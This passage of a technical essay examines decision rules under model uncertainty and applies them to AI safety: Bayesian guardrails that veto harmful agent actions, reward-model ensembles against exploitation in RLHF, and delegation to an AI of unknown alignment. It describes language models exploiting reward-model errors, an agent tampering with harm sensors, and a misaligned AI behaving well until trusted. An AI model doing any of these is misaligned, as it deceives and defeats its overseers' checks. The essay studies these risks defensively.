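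### The same choices today, different ones tomorrow

Two agents that rank all acts the same way can disagree after learning the same evidence. In the three-state example of Frick and colleagues, an agent with α = 3/4 ranks all acts exactly as a maxmin agent with a smaller set of models does, and both value a bet that pays 1 in state 1 at 1/3. Both then learn that state 3 has not occurred, and each updates its models one by one. The first agent's probabilities for state 1 now run from 2/7 to 10/11, and it values the bet at 0.44. The second agent's run from 1/2 to 4/5, and it values the bet at 0.50. If offered a sure 0.47 in place of the bet, the first agent takes it and the second keeps the bet.

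Someone who calibrates α from an agent's current choices therefore can't predict how cautious the agent will be after it learns something. The agent's designer has to specify the set and α separately.

Updating models one by one also has a more basic defect: the agent may never learn which model is right. Suppose it thinks an urn like Ellsberg's has either 20 or 40 black balls. It draws 90 balls, replacing each one, and sees 30 red, 20 black and 40 yellow. This result is about a million times more likely if there are 20 black balls, but it is possible under both models, so the agent keeps both. At α = 0.9 it values the bet on black at 22 both before and after the draws. A smooth agent with equal weights and θ = 0.05 starts at 27.6 and ends at 20.0, because Bayes' rule has moved nearly all its weight to one model. To learn anything here, an alpha-maxmin agent needs a further rule for discarding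 models that have predicted badly, and such a rule requires something like weights.

### How far the true model's weight can fall

The smooth agent's limit under a model of weight *w* is ln(1/*w*)/θ, so it loosens whenever evidence counts against that model. A run of misleading evidence might push the weight on the true model close to zero just before the agent faces a proposal that is ruinous under that model.

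In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state a bound on this danger from earlier work by Cohen and others. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its starting value. The observations need not be independent, so the bound applies even when the agent's own actions determine what it sees next.

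The proof looks at the inverse of the weight. Let *w* be the current weight on the true model, *p*(*z*) the probability that this model gives to the next observation *z*, and *q*(*z*) the average probability over all the agent's models. Bayes' rule changes the weight to *w* · *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*). Since the true model generates the observations, the average of the new inverse weight is

Σ *p*(*z*) · *q*(*z*)/(*w* · *p*(*z*)) = Σ *q*(*z*)/*w* ≤ 1/*w*,

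where the sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true model. So the inverse weight never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could profit on average by buying and waiting for that to happen.

Putting this bound into the exponential limit gives a limit for a learning agent. If the true model starts with weight *w*₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ no accepted act loses more than

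ln(1/(δ*w*₀))/θ

under the true model. With *w*₀ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and θ = 1, this is ln(2000) = 7.6.

| Chance that the limit fails | Lowest weight on the true model | Exponential limit, θ = 1 | Limit under averaging, if the best gain is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no learning | 0.01 | 4.61 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | 7.60 | 1,999 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 99,999 |

The 5% applies to the agent's whole lifetime, because the weight stays above the floor at all times simultaneously. If the agent also keeps running totals, its cumulative expected loss is at most the same 7.6.

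The bound also limits how much learning can loosen the protection on average. The chance that the limit ever rises by *x*/θ or more above its starting level is at most exp(−*x*). Integrating this over *x* ≥ 0 gives 1, so the highest value the limit ever reaches is on average at most (ln(1/*w*₀) + 1)/θ, which is 5.6 in the example.

These results assume that the true model is in the agent's list with a positive starting weight, and that the agent updates exactly. When no listed model is true, learning can remove caution that the agent still needs. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's two models put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.7. An act pays 1 on tails and loses 1.3 on heads. On average, it gains 0.08 under the first model and loses 0.61 under the second, while its true average is a loss of 0.15. With equal weights and θ = 1, the agent refuses the act. After 100 tosses with 50 heads,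 the odds in favour of the first model are about 800 to 1. Almost all the weight is then on one model, so a concave φ imposes almost no penalty, and the agent accepts the act every time it is offered.

Bengio and colleagues note that the weight in such a case ends up on whichever models are closest to the truth in relative entropy. The closest model can still be wrong about the act being considered.

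### A veto for every credible model

An agent can also use the weights to choose which models to include in the set. Bengio and colleagues rank the models from most to least likely and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction *c* of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If *c* is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent can reject any act for which some kept model gives a chance of harm above a threshold. As long as the true model is in the set, the true chance of harm from any remaining act is no higher than that threshold.

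Their rule would be a guardrail that checks each action an AI proposes, and it gives every kept model a strict veto. With a starting weight of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, *c* must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail has to consult models that have become very unlikely.

In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chooses among 10 options for up to 25 rounds. Each option has 10 features that are on or off, and its average reward is the number of active features that also appear in a hidden list. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the agent "dies" and the episode ends, so the options with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and updates them after each reward. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

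With *c* close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With *c* close to 1, it rarely intervened, and deaths were frequent. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the chance of harm over all the models, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But the guarantee holds only for very small *c*. With 1,024 equally likely lists and δ = 0.05, *c* has to be below 0.00005, and at values that small the agent hardly acts.

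A guardrail of this kind also has to learn what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two models with a harm variable, which records actual harm in one and harm reported by sensors in the other. As long as the sensors work, both models make the same predictions, so more data doesn't change their relative weights. The agent keeps both in its set if *c* is small enough. If the first model also classifies tampering with the sensors as harm, its veto can stop the agent's first attempt to tamper.

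### What an agent can compute step by step

Most methods for planning over many steps rely on *dynamic programming*, in which the agent works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that might come next, without considering whole plans. The standard setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent moves between states with probabilities that depend on its current state and action. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies which rules for combining models allow this shortcut when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

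The analysis covers rules that depend only on how an act's expected value is distributed across the models, and that never rate an act lower for doing better. It distinguishes a static case, in which one model is right throughout, from a resampled case, in which nature draws a new model at every step.

| Rule for combining the models | One model throughout | A fresh model at each step |
|---|---|---|
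| worst case | yes | yes |
| best case | yes | yes |
| averaging | no | yes |
| exponential smooth rule | no | no |
| average over the worst fraction | no | no |
| alpha-maxmin, α strictly between 0 and 1 | no | no |

The last row follows from their theorem that only the first three rules can ever qualify. The "yes" entries also require the uncertainty about each state to be independent of the uncertainty about the others, and the set of possible probabilities to have no gaps.

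Dynamic programming discounts the future by a constant factor, so a suitable rule has to value a tenth of a bet at a tenth of the value of the whole. The exponential agent with θ = 0.05 values the full bet on black at 17.1 but a tenth of it at 2.85 instead of 1.71. A suitable rule must also value two independent risks at the sum of their separate values. The average over the worst 5% fails this requirement. If each of two independent acts loses 1 under models with 5% of the weight and nothing otherwise, that average is −1 for either act alone but only −1.05 for the two together, instead of −2.

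Alpha-maxmin passes both of these tests but fails a third, because working backwards and judging the whole plan at once can give different values. For example, a prize of 1 lies behind two gates, each of which opens with an unknown probability between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9, the agent values a prize behind one gate at 0.1. If it works backwards, it values the prize behind both gates at 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. If it judges the whole plan at once, the chance that both gates open also lies between 0 and 1, so it values the plan at 0.1.

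In the static case, working backwards with average probabilities fails because the agent learns. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process pays 1 each period and then continues with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each period of delay halves a payment's value. The process is worth 2 · ln 2 = 1.386, but working backwards with the average chance of continuing, one-half, gives 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 · 1.386 = 1.347. This is too low because a process that has survived one period probably has a high chance of continuing, and is then worth 1.545 rather than 1.386.

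The resampled case avoids this difficulty by assuming that survival carries no information. This assumption let an exponential agent accept a large act in 100 small steps.

An agent can still use one of the excluded rules, but each way of doing so has a drawback. It can add its current weights, or other records of the past, to the description of each state, which makes the number of states much larger. It can apply the rule separately at each step, which changes what the rule protects against. Or it can give up dynamic programming and improve a whole policy by small adjustments, as *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) does. In general, that paper's basic method is guaranteed only to approach a point where no small adjustment helps, which may not be the best policy.

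### Pessimism that fades as data arrive

Several recent methods apply a cautious rule at each step and let the data determine how much the caution matters. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) study what they call a Bayesian risk Markov decision process, in which an agent keeps weights on possible transition probabilities and, at each step, averages over the worst fraction of them. A smaller fraction makes the agent more cautious.

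They prove that, with plenty of data, this agent underestimates the true value of a policy on average. The shortfall at each step is proportional to σ/√*N*, where *N* is the number of observations and σ measures how much observations vary. The multiplier is 0.8 if the agent averages over the worst half of the models, 1.4 for the worst fifth, 1.75 for the worst tenth and 2.67 for the worst hundredth. With 100 times as much data, the shortfall is a tenth as large.

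Caution fades faster under the exponential rule than under the worst-fraction rule. If the weights are spread in a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the exponential agent deducts θ*s*²/2, and *s*² shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. With θ = 1 and *s* starting at 1, collecting 100 times the data cuts the exponential deduction from 0.5 to 0.005, while the deduction for the worst fifth falls from 1.4 to 0.14. A designer who wants the agent to stay noticeably cautious with a large dataset therefore has to raise θ as the data accumulate, or use the worst-fraction rule.

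An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions out of pessimism never finds out whether they are good. Researchers measure the resulting loss by *regret*, the total shortfall against an agent that knows the true model and always chooses the best action. Wang and Zhou analyse a problem in which the agent picks one of several options in each of *T* rounds, after seeing relevant information. Their bound on regret grows roughly like √*T*, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. But the bound also contains the factor (4√π · e) raised to the power (2 − *a*)/(1 − *a*), where *a* is 0 for no caution, 0.5 for the worst half and 0.9 for the worst tenth. This factor is about 370 with no caution, 7,000 for the worst half and 10¹⁴ for the worst tenth. The theorem therefore guarantees that a cautious agent eventually learns, but gives almost no information about its regret over any realistic number of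 rounds.

The experiments compare the cautious agent with Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one model and acts as if it were true. The cautious agent draws several models at random according to its weights and, for each option, uses the worst of the resulting estimates. To use the worst tenth, it draws ten models. With ten options, agents that used the worst half or the worst fifth had less regret than Thompson sampling. The agent that used the worst tenth had the least regret after about 50,000 rounds and the most after 200,000.

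Wang and Zhou also tested a small game in which a player crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in it. A player who falls in has an unknown probability of getting out on each attempt. When that probability was 0.1, the most cautious agent, which used the worst 1% of the models, did best. At 0.2, the worst 10% was best, and at 0.6 and 0.8, the worst 20% was best. So the best degree of caution depended on how hard it was to get out of a hole, which the agent did not know at the start. The most cautious agent also needed about 250 seconds of computing, compared with 10 for Thompson sampling.

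Taking the worst of ten draws makes the agent more cautious, but it also makes its behaviour less random than a single draw does, so the agent relies more on what it already knows. Wang and Zhou attribute part of the improvement to this, which means these results don't isolate the value of caution.

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, argue against a fixed degree of caution. Their agent judges each action by a chosen quantile of its value across the models. The quantile starts low, when data are scarce, and rises as the agent learns, especially for actions it has seldom tried, so the agent moves from pessimism to optimism. Its regret also grows roughly like √*T*. They criticise the earlier approach because its theoretical version adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, which is largest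 at the start, when the agent most needs protection.

But a low quantile is the same thing as value-at-risk, so this form of early caution sets no loss limit for unlikely models.

### Several reward models for one language model

Developers who train a language model with human feedback face a similar choice. They first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, so its scores rise while its answers get worse. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The usual combinations are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With equal weights on the reward models, these correspond respectively to model averaging, maxmin and the approximation to the smooth rule.

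The table compares three possible answers, each scored by five reward models:

| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Exponential, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.58 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.22 |

The mean gives a high score to an answer that four reward models rate highly and one rates very low, and the other methods don't. The variance penalty also lowers the score of the third answer, even though no reward model rates it below the first. The exponential rule avoids this mistake and ranks the third answer first, without needing more computation.

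The best-known tests are two papers from 2023. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) found that the minimum and the variance penalty both reduced the exploitation of reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al.) found that combining reward models helped but did not stop the exploitation, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. As in the coin example, when every model in the set shares an error, they all agree, and no rule that responds to disagreement can help. Both papers used language models far smaller than today's.

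### Delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown

Sometimes the uncertainty is about the AI itself. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who must decide how much to rely on an AI that may share the designer's aims or work against them. Like Hurwicz, they have the designer weigh the best case against the worst. They use η for the weight on the worst case, which is α here.

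The decision is whom to treat. A treated person who benefits counts as 1, a treated person who is harmed counts as −1, and an untreated person counts as 0. The designer knows the share *p* of a group that would benefit, but not which people they are. The AI can tell people apart by using further data, such as scans or genetic markers. The designer controls two things:

- *The treatment rate.* The designer fixes the share of the group that receives treatment, and the AI chooses the people.
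- *The informativeness of the data.* The designer gives the AI only data for which a person's chance of benefiting, given the data, stays between a lower and an upper bound.

In the best case, the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as the bounds allow. In the worst case, it is misaligned and the data are as useful for doing harm as the bounds allow.

Let *p* be 4/9 and α be 5/8. Suppose the designer puts no limits on the data and sets a treatment rate of 4/9. An aligned AI treats exactly the people who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, and a misaligned AI treats only people who are harmed, for −4/9. The value is (5/8)(−4/9) + (3/8)(4/9) = −1/9, so the designer does better without the AI, since treating no one is worth 0. Suppose instead that the designer allows only data under which everyone's chance of benefiting is at least 1/3, and treats one person in six. An aligned AI can still find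 people who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. At worst, a misaligned AI treats people with a one-third chance of benefiting, for −1/18. The value is 1/36, so the designer delegates.

Under alpha-maxmin with α = 5/8, the designer accepts a worst-case loss of up to 3/5 of the best-case gain. Without bounds on the data, the loss equals the gain, and changing the treatment rate alone can't improve that ratio because it changes both by the same amount. Restricting the data does improve it, and the best restriction is asymmetric. In a group where most people would not benefit, the designer should let the AI identify the people who clearly need treatment, but not the people whom treatment would clearly harm. In a group where most people would benefit, the designer should do the reverse.

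For a group with *p* below 1/2, the optimal design follows from a short calculation. With a lower bound *l* and no upper bound, at most a share *r* = (*p* − *l*)/(1 − *l*) of the group can be certain to benefit, and the designer treats that share. The best case is *r* and the worst case is *r*(2*l* − 1), so the value is

*r* · (1 − 2α(1 − *l*)),

which is highest at *l* = 1 − √((1 − *p*)/(2α)), or at *l* = 0 when this is negative. For *p* = 4/9 the results are:

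| α | Lower bound on the chance of benefiting | Share treated, and best-case payoff | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.056 |
| 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.087 | −0.019 |
| 0.9 or more | no delegation | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns trace what Fudenberg and Liang call the risk-reward frontier, the pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs that no design can improve on. The first best-case gains require relatively small worst-case losses. At α = 0.75 the designer gains 4.6 units in the best case for each unit lost in the worst case, but only one unit at α = 0.25.

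With several groups, the designer relies on the AI first where *p* is closest to 1/2. By the calculation above, the designer relies on the AI for a group exactly when the distance between *p* and 1/2 is less than (1 − α)/(2α). In the paper's example, three age groups have success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. As α rises, the designer stops relying on the AI for the third group at α = 0.56, for the second at 0.71 and for the first at 0.9. A success rate closer to 1/2 leaves more room for a protective lower bound, which can't be higher than *p*.

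The protection depends on the bounds being correct. In the example with *l* = 1/3, suppose the data let the AI pick out people who are certain to be harmed. The worst case is then −1/6 instead of −1/18, three times the loss the designer agreed to. The treatment rate still caps the loss at 1/6, and it is much easier to check than the bounds because the designer only has to count how many people received treatment. A designer who doubts the bounds should therefore allow for them being wrong when setting the rate.

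The designer also has no weights, so a belief that the AI is 99% likely to be aligned changes nothing. Fudenberg and Liang list as future work a dynamic version in which the designer would learn about the AI's alignment from its results. A smooth agent could do this, but the results might not show whether the AI is aligned. An AI that is misaligned but behaves well until someone trusts it with a large decision produces the same record during a trial as an aligned one. The two hypotheses then keep their relative weights however long the trial lasts, like the two models of the harm sensors. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses and the misaligned one starts with a weight of 0.01. After any number of successful trials, an exponential agent with θ = 1 still refuses to delegate a decision that would lose more than 4.61 if the AI turned against it.
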